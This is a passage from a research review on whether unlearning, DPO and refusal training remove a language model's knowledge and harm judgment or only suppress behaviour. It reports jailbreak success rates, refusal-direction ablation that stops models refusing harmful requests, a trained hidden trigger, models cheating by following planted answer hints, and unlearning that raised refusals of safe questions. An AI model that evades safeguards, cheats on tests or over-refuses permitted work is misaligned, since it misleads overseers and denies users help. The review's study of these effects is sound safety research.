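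The training objectives probably explain much of this disagreement. Training on random labels rewards only a different answer, which the model can produce by changing the last few steps of its computation. RMU rewards different activations, so it directly removes what a probe would read. But unlike LEACE, RMU doesn't guarantee that linear classifiers will fail, and the knowledge may remain. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' relearning test, Llama regained nearly all its original performance after RMU.

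The result also depends on which information the probe is trained to detect. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether models still showed signs of having memorized particular passages, such as a software license, after unlearning. They trained a probe to separate several memorized passages from close paraphrases, then tested it on a passage it hadn't seen, so it couldn't succeed by learning the words. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all changed what a small language model wrote but left this signal in place. After RMU, one probe can therefore fail to find the answers to biology questions while another still detects memorized text.

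Some of that signal doesn't come from memorization. A network with random weights, which had memorized nothing, produced an average signal of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained network, though in different layers. Rupa and Andy also warn against treating very low probe accuracy as proof of erasure. If a probe is wrong 90% of the time on a balanced two-way choice, reversing its answers makes it right 90% of the time. They therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

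### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers can retrain a small image classifier from scratch on data that leaves out a class, which gives them the reference model that language researchers lack. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned classifiers with classifiers retrained this way. The table shows how accurately the classifier's own output and a linear probe on its last internal layer identify images from the forgotten classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 image classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

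| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 1 class: output | CIFAR-10, 1 class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: output | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 5.5% | 56.9% |

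SCRUB trains a copy of the original classifier to produce different outputs from the original on the forget set and matching outputs elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, random-label training removed the class from the model's output but left almost all information about it in the representation.

Even when a classifier had been retrained without the missing class, a probe could pick out 77.4% of that class's images, presumably because features learned from the other classes helped identify them. The probe score of 75% after SCRUB is below this baseline, so it isn't evidence of leftover knowledge. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the probe scored at least 24 percentage points higher after each of the three methods than it did on the retrained classifier.

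In these classifiers, the final layer has a list of weights for each class, which normally points toward the average representation of that class. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from that average and left the other classes mostly aligned. Changing only the final layer produced similar accuracy on both forgotten and retained classes, so the usual output tests don't distinguish this change from unlearning that reaches deeper. When they forced each class's weights to equal its average representation, much less of the forgotten class could be recovered.

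Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared whole representations using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, classifiers retrained without that class had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another. Three unlearning methods reduced output accuracy on the class to 0% and kept it at 97% or higher on the rest, but the resulting classifiers had similarities of only 0.52, 0.60 and 0.09 to the retrained ones. The original classifier scored 0.58. The score of 0.09 shows that unlearning altered the representation in a way that retraining would not, but it doesn't show that the class was still well represented.

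Language models may behave differently from image classifiers. A classifier has a separate output for each class and can stop using one of them, but a language model has no single output for flattery or virology.

### Effects on neighboring knowledge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that unlearning some harmful answers also suppressed harmful answers on other subjects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer to unlearn and a refusal to learn, plus 1,000 ordinary conversations as the retain set. Their main method combined NPO with training on the refusals. They then asked the models 100 different harmful questions, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

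| Training | Llama 3.1: harmful answers | Mistral: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| Refusals added | 54.3% | 27.3% |
| Refusals added and harmful answers unlearned | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The figures are for ten manually written jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that a program revised after each attempt still succeeded 15% of the time with Llama and 26% with Mistral.

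This ripple effect probably has several causes. Harmful answers to different questions formed a cluster in the original model's activations, so training against some of them could also affect the rest. The answers also shared steps, such as using a false identity, and opening phrases, such as "Here's a plan." In an answer to a question outside the forget set, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 51% to 0.004%.

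Benign knowledge survived much better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned material. For example, after unlearning how to attach a card-skimming device, the model had to explain how cash machines work and guard against fraud. Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of these questions and Mistral to 99%. This is an encouraging sign that a model can still explain the unlearned subject, since a model that can describe fraud protection still knows a good deal about fraud. But the test measured only how helpful the answers to harmless questions were, and a helpful answer may be less precise than the original model's.

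The models also refused more of a separate set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous. Llama's refusals rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, and Mistral's from 2.8% to 7.2%. Llama gave no harmful answers to undisguised questions after this training, so these results don't show whether it had become worse at judging danger or merely stricter. The effect also depended on the method, as RMU raised Llama's refusals only to 11.6% and slightly lowered Mistral's.

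The ripple effect was weaker for harms that don't follow a specific procedure. Many of the remaining failures involved discrimination, hate, or requests whose harm depends on context, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality. There are many ways to write a prejudiced essay or to flatter someone, and unlearning a few leaves others available.

Side effects can also be hard to anticipate. Gandikota and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy on safe subjects close to the erased ones after both RMU and ELM. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to predict which subjects would suffer by comparing a model's internal features before and after unlearning:

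1. They ran the original and the unlearned model on the same 200 million tokens of general text and recorded the activations at one layer.
2. They trained a network called a crosscoder to describe both sets of activations with one shared dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
3. They found the features that had become weaker or stronger.
4. Another language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most and gave it a subject label, such as "religion."

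The labels predicted which subjects three RMU-edited models had got worse on with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses. An outsider with the two sets of weights could apply the method without access to the unlearning data. However, it establishes a correlation rather than a cause. The evaluation used academic subjects, so it doesn't show that the same comparison would reveal a loss in judging insults or dangerous requests.

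### Whether the model can still recognize danger

After unlearning, a model may no longer know how to make a weapon but still recognize that a request for one is dangerous. Some requests take more knowledge to judge than others. Anyone can see the danger in a request to make a virus spread more easily, but a question about one step of a laboratory procedure may worry only a virologist who knows what the step is for. A model that has unlearned virology could therefore still recognize the obvious cases but be unable to recognize the subtle ones or explain what is wrong with them.

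The standard benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues' WMDP, doesn't test whether a model can still recognize a dangerous request. It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The questions test factual knowledge, not judgment about requests. They mostly leave out defensive knowledge, such as safety procedures, because a model that lost it would be less useful to legitimate users. Researchers use a general test called MMLU to check what the model retained. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still evaluates the removal of hazardous knowledge this way. A model that could no longer recognize a dangerous request and one that still could might both score at chance on WMDP and keep their MMLU scores.

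The ripple experiments offer some indirect evidence. After unlearning, the probability of "Here" as the first word of an answer about sabotaging a high-security laboratory fell from 23% to almost zero. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, it barely changed, from 93.4% to 92.8%. The model must still distinguish the two contexts to suppress the word in only one of them. But it might do so from alarming words in the question, which would also fit its increased refusals of safe questions that only look dangerous.

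Refusal rates are another indirect measure of whether a model recognizes harmful requests. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports tests of six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous biology. The original model refused 98% of a general set of harmful requests. A version edited with a variant of RMU also refused 98%, the standard RMU version refused less often, and a version edited with a method called IDK-AP refused none. So, depending on the method, unlearning one subject can remove a safeguard against harmful requests in general. But a model may recognize the danger and still comply, or refuse only because it is reacting to a single word.

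RMU pushes a model's activations for hazardous text toward one random vector, and Gandikota and colleagues found that activations on such text remained abnormal through all the later layers. A probe might therefore easily detect that a text belongs to the forget set, even though the model could no longer tell what the text meant. Describing the danger in the prompt might help a filtered model, but it could fail with an RMU model because RMU would also disrupt the activations for the description. ELM leaves activations closer to normal in the middle and later layers, so it may behave differently. In one sample, a model edited with ELM gave a muddled answer to a question about vaccine development and added, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue." One answer isn't enough to assess the model's judgment, but it illustrates how a model can express alarm without understanding the subject.

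A direct test would pair dangerous requests with harmless ones that use the same technical vocabulary. Before and after unlearning, researchers would ask the model to judge each request and score how much more likely it is to answer "dangerous" than "safe." The AUC of these scores would measure how well they separate the two kinds of request, and a general increase in caution wouldn't affect it. Researchers would also ask the model for its reasons and have experts grade them, since it can reach a correct verdict just by recognizing an alarming word. If the model is small enough to retrain, they could compare it with a version trained without the subject, to separate the loss caused by the unlearning method from the loss caused by the missing knowledge.

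## Training a model to refuse or to prefer harmless answers

Preference and refusal training, unlike unlearning, aims only to change what the assistant writes. It also keeps showing the model examples of what to avoid, which a toxicity filter does not. It should therefore be the kind of suppression most likely to leave understanding intact.

### How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let *P* be the preferred answer's probability in the model being trained, divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the original model. Let *N* be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is

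−log σ(β log *P* − β log *N*)

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to the two ratios. The expression simplifies to log(1 + (*N*/*P*)^β), the formula for negative preference optimization with *N*/*P* in place of *ρ*.

Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, *N*/*P* becomes 1/4 and the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss would fall just as far if the preferred answer's probability stayed the same and the rejected one's fell to a quarter, because the loss depends only on *N*/*P*.

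DPO therefore rewards a model for treating the two answers differently, which requires its computation to distinguish them. The distinction may be crude. For example, if every rejected answer contains a swear word, the model only needs to be sensitive to swear words.

### What happened to toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied where in a network DPO acts in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They trained a linear probe that separated toxic from harmless online comments with 94% accuracy, then selected the 128 stored vectors in the model's multilayer perceptrons that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. One of these vectors mainly made swear words more likely, and another promoted "delusional," "hypocritical" and "arrogant." Subtracting the swear-word vector from the last layer's activations lowered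 the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector affected what the model wrote.

Each DPO training pair consisted of two GPT-2 continuations of a Wikipedia sentence, one generated normally and one generated while the probe steered the model toward toxicity. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model's toxicity had fallen to 0.208, with little damage to its ordinary predictions.

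The weights had hardly moved. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors were still there, promoting the same words. But the model now used them less. How much of a stored vector *v* a layer adds to its output depends on how well the layer's input *x* matches a second stored vector, the key *k*:

amount = *f*(*k* · *x*)

Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had together shifted *x* away from the keys of the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset that bypasses the toxic vectors, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors.

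Whether such an offset harms recognition depends on how evenly it applies to toxic and harmless text. Suppose a toxic text scores 3 along the toxicity direction and a harmless one scores 1. If training subtracts 2 from both, they score 1 and −1, and a probe needs only a new threshold to separate them. If training subtracts 2 from the toxic text alone, both score 1 and a probe along this direction can't separate them. Lee and colleagues measured how toxic the model's own writing was and how strongly the toxic vectors responded during it, so their results fit either case.

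Their explanation also turned out to be incomplete, because quieter toxic neurons account for only part of the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models. They then took each untrained model and set only its toxic neurons to the average activation they had after DPO. These were the 256 neurons whose stored vectors pointed most nearly in the toxic direction. The change reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity that DPO had produced.

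| Model | Untrained | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The entries are toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the GPT-2 figures don't match theirs. The last column shows where the rest of the drop came from. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the activations less toward toxicity, and the others pushed them more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that helped lower toxicity into four groups, including many whose stored vectors point *away* from toxicity and which became more active. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did in two models and more than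 DPO did in the other two, but it also made the text somewhat worse.

A change this widespread is harder to explain as a bypass around a few intact components. It could alter how a model reads toxic text as well as how it continues it. Still, the individual changes were small, and the stored vectors again kept a similarity of 0.99.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They trained base models on machine-generated pairs about a single behavior and scored what the models wrote. Later researchers have studied fully trained assistants and looked for the judgment that leads a model to refuse.

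### Judging harm and declining the request

To refuse a request for the right reason, a model has to judge it harmful and then decline it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that these steps leave separate traces at two places in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the entire prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

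They defined two clusters of activations from requests that the model handled correctly, one for harmful requests it refused and one for harmless requests it accepted. They then compared these clusters with activations from requests it handled incorrectly. For harmful requests that the model accepted, activations at the end of the request were mostly closer to the harmful cluster, but by the end of the prompt they were closer to the harmless cluster. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In many of these cases, the activations at the end of the request matched the correct cluster even though the model responded incorrectly.

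The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives one direction at the end of the request and another at the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that the direction at the end of the prompt controls refusal. Removing it (refusal ablation) stops a model from declining harmful requests, and adding it makes the model decline harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues call the direction at the end of the request the harmfulness direction. Adding it also makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things.

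Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to harmless requests. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No."

The first result is stronger than the second. A model begins with "Certainly" when it complies, so a push toward refusal alone would not produce that word. In the second result, however, "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely regardless of the model's judgment.

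They also retrained models to accept harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request barely changed. A detector built on this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of a set of persuasively worded requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a model made for detecting unsafe text, correctly classified 17.8%.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the separation between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in some of the late layers. All five model families tested showed the same general structure.

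Chua and colleagues also averaged a model's activations over the first 32 tokens of its answer. Some requests disguise their purpose so well that the activations at the end of the request look harmless. Once the model began writing a harmful answer, its activations usually moved toward the harmful side, though only part of the way for one kind of disguise.

Chua and colleagues found this direction by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, and they conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it. They may be right, but harmful answers also use different words, so a classifier that only counts words might separate the two sets too, as one did in Laubrock's authorship task.

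Their remedy is to tie the two signals together. For a harmful request, let *p*_harm and *p*_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions. Training then minimizes

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

which is zero only when both cosines reach a margin *m*. For harmless requests, a similar term penalizes any positive cosine, and the same terms apply to the activations during the answer. This cut the success rate of attempts to get past refusals to less than a quarter in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. It also brought the two directions closer together in the layers it targeted. That may have a cost, because an observer who reads the activations there would find it harder to tell what the model makes of a request from whether it is about to refuse.

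These studies show that judgment and refusal can be separated in a finished assistant. Neither follows a model through its original refusal training, so they don't show whether that training weakened the judgment, left it unchanged or helped create it.

### A hidden trigger, trained in and out again

A 2024 forum post, *An experiment on hidden cognition*, followed a behavior from beginning to end to test whether a model still keeps track of information it has stopped acting on. Each prompt to Llama 3 8B Instruct listed nine facts about an invented user, such as age, gender, education and marital status, followed by a request to explain a topic.

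The author first trained the model to include a form of the word "surprise" in its explanation whenever the user's details met a complicated condition. For example, an employed man met it only if he had a doctorate, and an unemployed man only if he was married. For women, the condition depended on a different set of facts. The author made the condition complicated so that a probe could hardly detect it with high accuracy unless the model had already evaluated most of it.

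After 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time. The author then trained it to write normal explanations for everyone, and about 200 examples were enough to eliminate the behavior. At each stage, the author used a linear probe to predict whether the condition held from the activations at the start of the answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Stage | Probe accuracy |
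|---|---|
| Before any training | 74% |
| After learning the behavior | 100% |
| After the behavior was gone | about 90% |
| After 50 times more training than removal needed | about 85% |

The starting figure is well above chance because single facts give a good hint. By the probabilities in the post, about 58% of the women and 29% of the men met the condition, and a separate probe could identify gender perfectly. The last two figures show that the model didn't return to its starting point. The behavior disappeared almost at once, while the information behind it faded slowly and only in part, much as the unused grammar rules did in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

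The author, however, calls it "a quite uninformative experiment with weak experiment design." The main problem is that it is unclear what the 90% figure means. The model may still evaluate the whole condition but represent the result less cleanly, or it may evaluate only some branches of the condition. The author probed individual facts and branches to find out, but the results were too messy to interpret. Meaningless details would have made a better trigger, because the model presumably already uses a person's age and gender to some extent, which confounds the baseline.

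The author also doubts that the result carries over to the behaviors that worry people most, because those would arise unintentionally and this one came from deliberate training on an explicit rule. The model was fairly small, and the author trained it with a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

In a brief side test, the author asked the model for the median of a list of numbers. One version of the prompt included a statement that the answer would help with a harmful plan, and the model refused. A probe could recover the correct median about equally well in both versions, so the model seems to have worked out the answer it declined to give.

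### Whether safety training sharpens the distinction

Training a model to refuse some requests and not others pushes it to separate the two kinds. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this in an artificial language where they controlled what counted as unsafe. As in ordinary requests, safety depended on the combination of a task and its object. For example, a request for a bicycle design or a history of bombs is safe, but a request for a bomb design is not.

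They trained a small transformer to follow instructions in this language and then to give an empty answer to unsafe ones. For each input, they compared the distance from its activations to the average unsafe activation with the distance to the average safe one:

τ = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average

τ should be positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones. After safety training, the two kinds of input formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. Stronger training, such as DPO, pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did. The weight changes affected almost only unsafe inputs, moving their activations in directions that the old weights could barely produce.

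The network had already learned to follow instructions, so better instruction-following can't explain the clusters. But the clusters may reflect the decision to refuse more than the judgment of harm, like those that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the prompt. Jain and colleagues averaged the activations from the last token of the input onward, which includes the positions where the model is producing its answer. Safe inputs led to many different answers, while unsafe inputs all led to the same empty one. Disguised unsafe inputs also fit this reading, since their activations lay close to those of safe inputs when the disguise worked.

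A single direction also came to account for about 62% of the variation in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. The model had come to treat unsafe inputs as similar to one another, which is all it needs to refuse them. If the same happens in real assistants, they might get better at noticing that a request is harmful but worse at telling one kind of harm from another, though Jain and colleagues did not test this.

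A 2026 comparison of 14 models covers real systems. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used 16 pairs of questions with similar wording, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The measure is the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations along the direction that joins them, in standard deviations, which makes it a close relative of d′. Two Llama models appear in both a base and an instruction-tuned version:

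| Model | Base (95% interval) | Instruction-tuned (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 (0.76 to 2.70) | 5.67 (4.03 to 10.30) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 (0.52 to 1.63) | 8.37 (3.64 to 7.95) |

Three of the four estimates fall outside their own intervals, which shows that a single figure from 16 pairs is unreliable. Even so, the intervals for base and tuned models don't overlap. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models scored between 4.6 and 8.4.

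Part of this difference may come from where Messenger measured the activations, which was at the last token of the question. Both questions in the example end with the same words, so a model scores well only if it has carried the distinction between "explosive device" and "birdhouse" forward to that token. An assistant has to carry it forward because its answer starts there. A base model may represent the distinction at the words themselves, which this measure would miss.

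Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to be enough to create the gap. The seventh instruction-tuned model, from Mistral, scored only 1.39 and complied with 95% of a set of harmful requests. Two other models, which outside developers had trained to follow instructions on data without refusals, scored 1.3 and 1.4. All three rarely refuse, and they separate harmful from harmless questions about as poorly as the base models do. Three models are a small sample, and they differ from the others in more than their safety training, but the results suggest that refusal training creates the gap.

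The gap can remain after a model stops refusing. One model that was further trained to comply still scored 5.45, though it complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Across all 14 models, a larger gap was only moderately correlated with less compliance (−0.55). This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw when they retrained models to accept harmful requests.

### Base and tuned models as harm detectors

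Testing recognition in the ordinary sense requires asking the model, because activations show only what information it could use. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, gave models a user's message and an assistant's reply and asked whether the reply was harmful. The table shows the AUC for each base model and its instruction-tuned version on three collections of labeled replies.

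| Model | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.520 → 0.811 | 0.657 → 0.794 | 0.596 → 0.752 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.555 → 0.809 | 0.657 → 0.702 | 0.528 → 0.817 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.778 → 0.875 | 0.677 → 0.861 | 0.681 → 0.961 |

The tuned version ranked the replies better in all nine comparisons. On a fourth dataset, two of the three tuned models did worse, but that dataset's labels mark whether a reply is a refusal, while the published prompts are about harm.

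Tuning made Mistral much better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones on BeaverTails, although the share of harmful replies it caught would suggest the opposite if taken alone. That share fell from 94% to 23%, and accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. But the published precision and accuracy imply that the false alarm rate fell even more steeply, from about 86% to 2%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3, while the criterion moved from −1.3 to 1.4 as the model went from calling nearly everything harmful to calling almost nothing harmful.

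This is the most direct evidence that a model can be better at recognizing harm after post-training. It doesn't establish that safety training caused the improvement, because tuned models are also better at following instructions. A base model may rank the replies poorly because it continues the text instead of judging them. The comparison is also harder to interpret because Azmat and colleagues gave the base models a one-line instruction and the tuned models a longer one that assigned them the role of safety agent and defined the risk. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts mostly affect the criterion, so the different wording may account for much of Mistral's shift toward "no," but it is less likely to explain a large rise in AUC.

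Another result is some evidence against the confound. Four worked examples in the prompt should make the task clear even to a base model, but they raised the AUC on BeaverTails only for Llama, from 0.520 to 0.617, and lowered it for the other two models. If misunderstanding had been the main problem, the examples should have helped more. But the examples also used different answer words, which alone can disrupt a model's ranking.

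Laubrock's results suggest that safety training would help here because post-training improves a judgment when the data contain examples of it. Refusal training contains many examples, since each refusal effectively labels a request as harmful and each helpful answer labels one as harmless. If so, the benefit should be greatest for requests like those in the training data. It may not extend to behaviors such as flattery, where the model is trained to prefer one answer over another but not to identify what was wrong with the rejected one.

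Researchers could separate the effects of safety training from those of learning to follow instructions by starting with a model that already follows instructions. They could train one copy on refusals and another on an equal amount of harmless conversation, then give both the same questions with the same prompt.

### Suppression that lasts

Researchers who develop better ways to suppress behavior rarely run such a test. A recent example is *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), a careful comparison in which the researchers gave models a bad behavior and then tried to remove it. One model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a note that a senior researcher had given E as the answer. Another, after training on insecure code, gave harmful advice on many different subjects.

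They scored each method on how far it removed the behavior, whether the behavior came back with further training, and how well the model kept its general ability. Their own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning and has the model continue from answers that have already started to go wrong, so that it learns to recover. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Method | Cheating after suppression | Cheating after retraining on 2,000 bad examples | Harmful advice after suppression | Harmful advice after retraining on 18,000 bad examples |
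|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Before suppression, the rates were 70.3% for cheating and 29.5% for harmful advice. The retraining figures show that two models can look almost equally well behaved but differ greatly in how easily the behavior returns. PEARL wasn't always the most durable method, since supervised fine-tuning held up better in a smaller model under heavy retraining on cheating.

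None of the three criteria measures recognition. The rates measure how often a model follows the hint or gives harmful advice, and the ability test measures how often it answers exam questions correctly. One of the rival methods uses recognition as a treatment, by training the misbehaving model to recognize text that it wrote itself. After this training, 5.2% of the model's answers were harmful, a higher share than after supervised fine-tuning.

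The cheating experiment would be an especially good place to add the missing measurement. The cheating model had learned to mention the hint in its reasoning, with sentences such as "Wait, I just noticed the hint." The examples used to suppress the cheating contain the same hint, followed by sound reasoning that never refers to it, so they train the model to stop mentioning hints as well as to stop following them. Afterwards, the model might no longer detect the hint, or it might detect it without mentioning it, and its exam answers would look the same either way. He, Jiang and colleagues already have each exam question with and without a hint, so they could ask every suppressed model whether the question contains one and compare its answers with those it gave before suppression.

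## When suppression spreads to related concepts and judgments

Training against a behavior can also affect how a model handles related subjects. After Llama 3.1 unlearned 100 harmful answers, it refused far more questions that only looked dangerous. Researchers have also found side effects in how models read the word "black," how much of a mind they attribute to animals and machines, and how well they play fictional villains. In each case, the model may have lost some understanding, or it may only respond differently by default.

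### Reading "black" as a color

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B for stereotypes that portray Black people as bad, guilty or armed. They gave the base and post-trained versions 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In each pair, the explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees with a statement such as "black is more related to grenade and white to walkman." The implicit prompt lists "walkman" and "grenade" and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other.

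The bias score is the share of answers that link "black" with the negative word. A model that rejects the stereotype should score near 0% on explicit prompts. Implicit prompts require the model to pair the words, so an unbiased model should score about 50%.

Post-training lowered explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, apparently because the model treats "black" as a color unless the prompt makes clear that it means a race. Telling the post-trained model to consider black and white purely as colors barely changed its implicit bias, which was 93.6%. Replacing the color words with names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered it to 38.5%, a slight lean against the stereotype.

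Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model resists a stereotype only when it represents the subject as race. They examined this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or color, and replaced the masked word's activations with those for "black" or "white" from one of the test prompts. The race-blind score compares the effects on the two answers:

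*r* = Δ*P*(color) − Δ*P*(race)

Each Δ*P* is the change in that answer's probability, averaged over the layers that supplied the activations. If the replacement raises the probability of "color" by 0.15 and lowers that of "race" by 0.05, the score is 0.20. A positive score means the activations suggest color, and a negative one means they suggest race.

| Words in the prompt | Base, implicit | Base, explicit | Post-trained, implicit | Post-trained, explicit |
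|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | −0.051 | 0.188 | 0.005 |
| The same, labeled as colors | −0.022 | −0.030 | 0.189 | 0.096 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.042 | −0.345 | −0.334 |

In the post-trained model, "black" with no explanation gets practically the same score as "black" labeled as a color. The model still has the concept of race, since names evoke it much more strongly than in the base model. Post-training seems to have changed how the model reads an ambiguous word by default. That can still impair recognition, because a model that reads "black" as a color won't notice that its word pairs could be taken as a racial stereotype.

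It is less certain that the base model was more aware of race. Sun and colleagues interpret its scores near zero as a sign that it represents both the racial and the color meanings. But its scores barely change even when the prompt contains racial names or explicitly defines the words as colors. The base model may be bad at answering the question about the masked word, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how it represents the words.

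In a second test, the models described the inserted activations in their own words. The post-trained model gave 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model on implicit prompts, but it also gave 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where the wording makes it clearer that race is the subject. Part of the drop may therefore occur because the post-trained model writes about race less readily.

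### Restoring the racial reading

If the color reading causes the bias, making the model read "black" as a race should reduce it. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the prompt "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. This reduced bias in the post-trained 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%, removing just over half of the excess above 50%. The insertion worked best in early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18.

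They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that respond to ambiguous mentions of black and white with statements about race. This lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. When they changed only the early layers, explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. Because 431 examples is so few, the training probably drew on knowledge the model already had. But many of the examples described discrimination, so the fine-tuning, unlike the activation test, may have taught the model to avoid the stereotype as well as to notice race.

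Sun and colleagues tested their mechanism in the 8B model, which mostly endorsed openly stated stereotypes (61.1% explicit bias), whereas the 70B model rejected them. This is a problem for their explanation, because the mechanism may operate differently in the larger model than in one with so little protection against open stereotypes.

The meaning of the implicit score is also debatable. English speakers associate the color black with death and danger, so a model that reads "black" as a color might pair it with "grenade" without any view about people. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased because a reader could plausibly take it racially. That is a reasonable way to measure potential harm, but it means the rise to 91.4% doesn't show that the model became more prejudiced. Researchers have long disputed what word association tests measure even in people, as *Inference-Time Reasoning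 Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) suggests instead that training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association intact. This would explain why implicit bias survives post-training, but not why it increased. It may have increased because a post-trained model follows the pairing instructions more consistently, so a mild preference shows up in nearly every answer.

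Tests of newer models also give different results depending on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Enkrypt AI, compared seven models on seven kinds of question. When the models had to fill a blank with a racial group, they refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. But open and indirect questions did not differ consistently. When the models agreed to choose between two groups for a position of authority, an open test of bias, they picked the stereotypical option 98% of the time.

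### Ignoring what a Black participant reports

In recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the word "Black" can have almost the opposite effect, where it does evoke race and the model then discards useful information. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, October 2026) showed this with a guessing game. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The model sees one chip and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its color, perhaps untruthfully.

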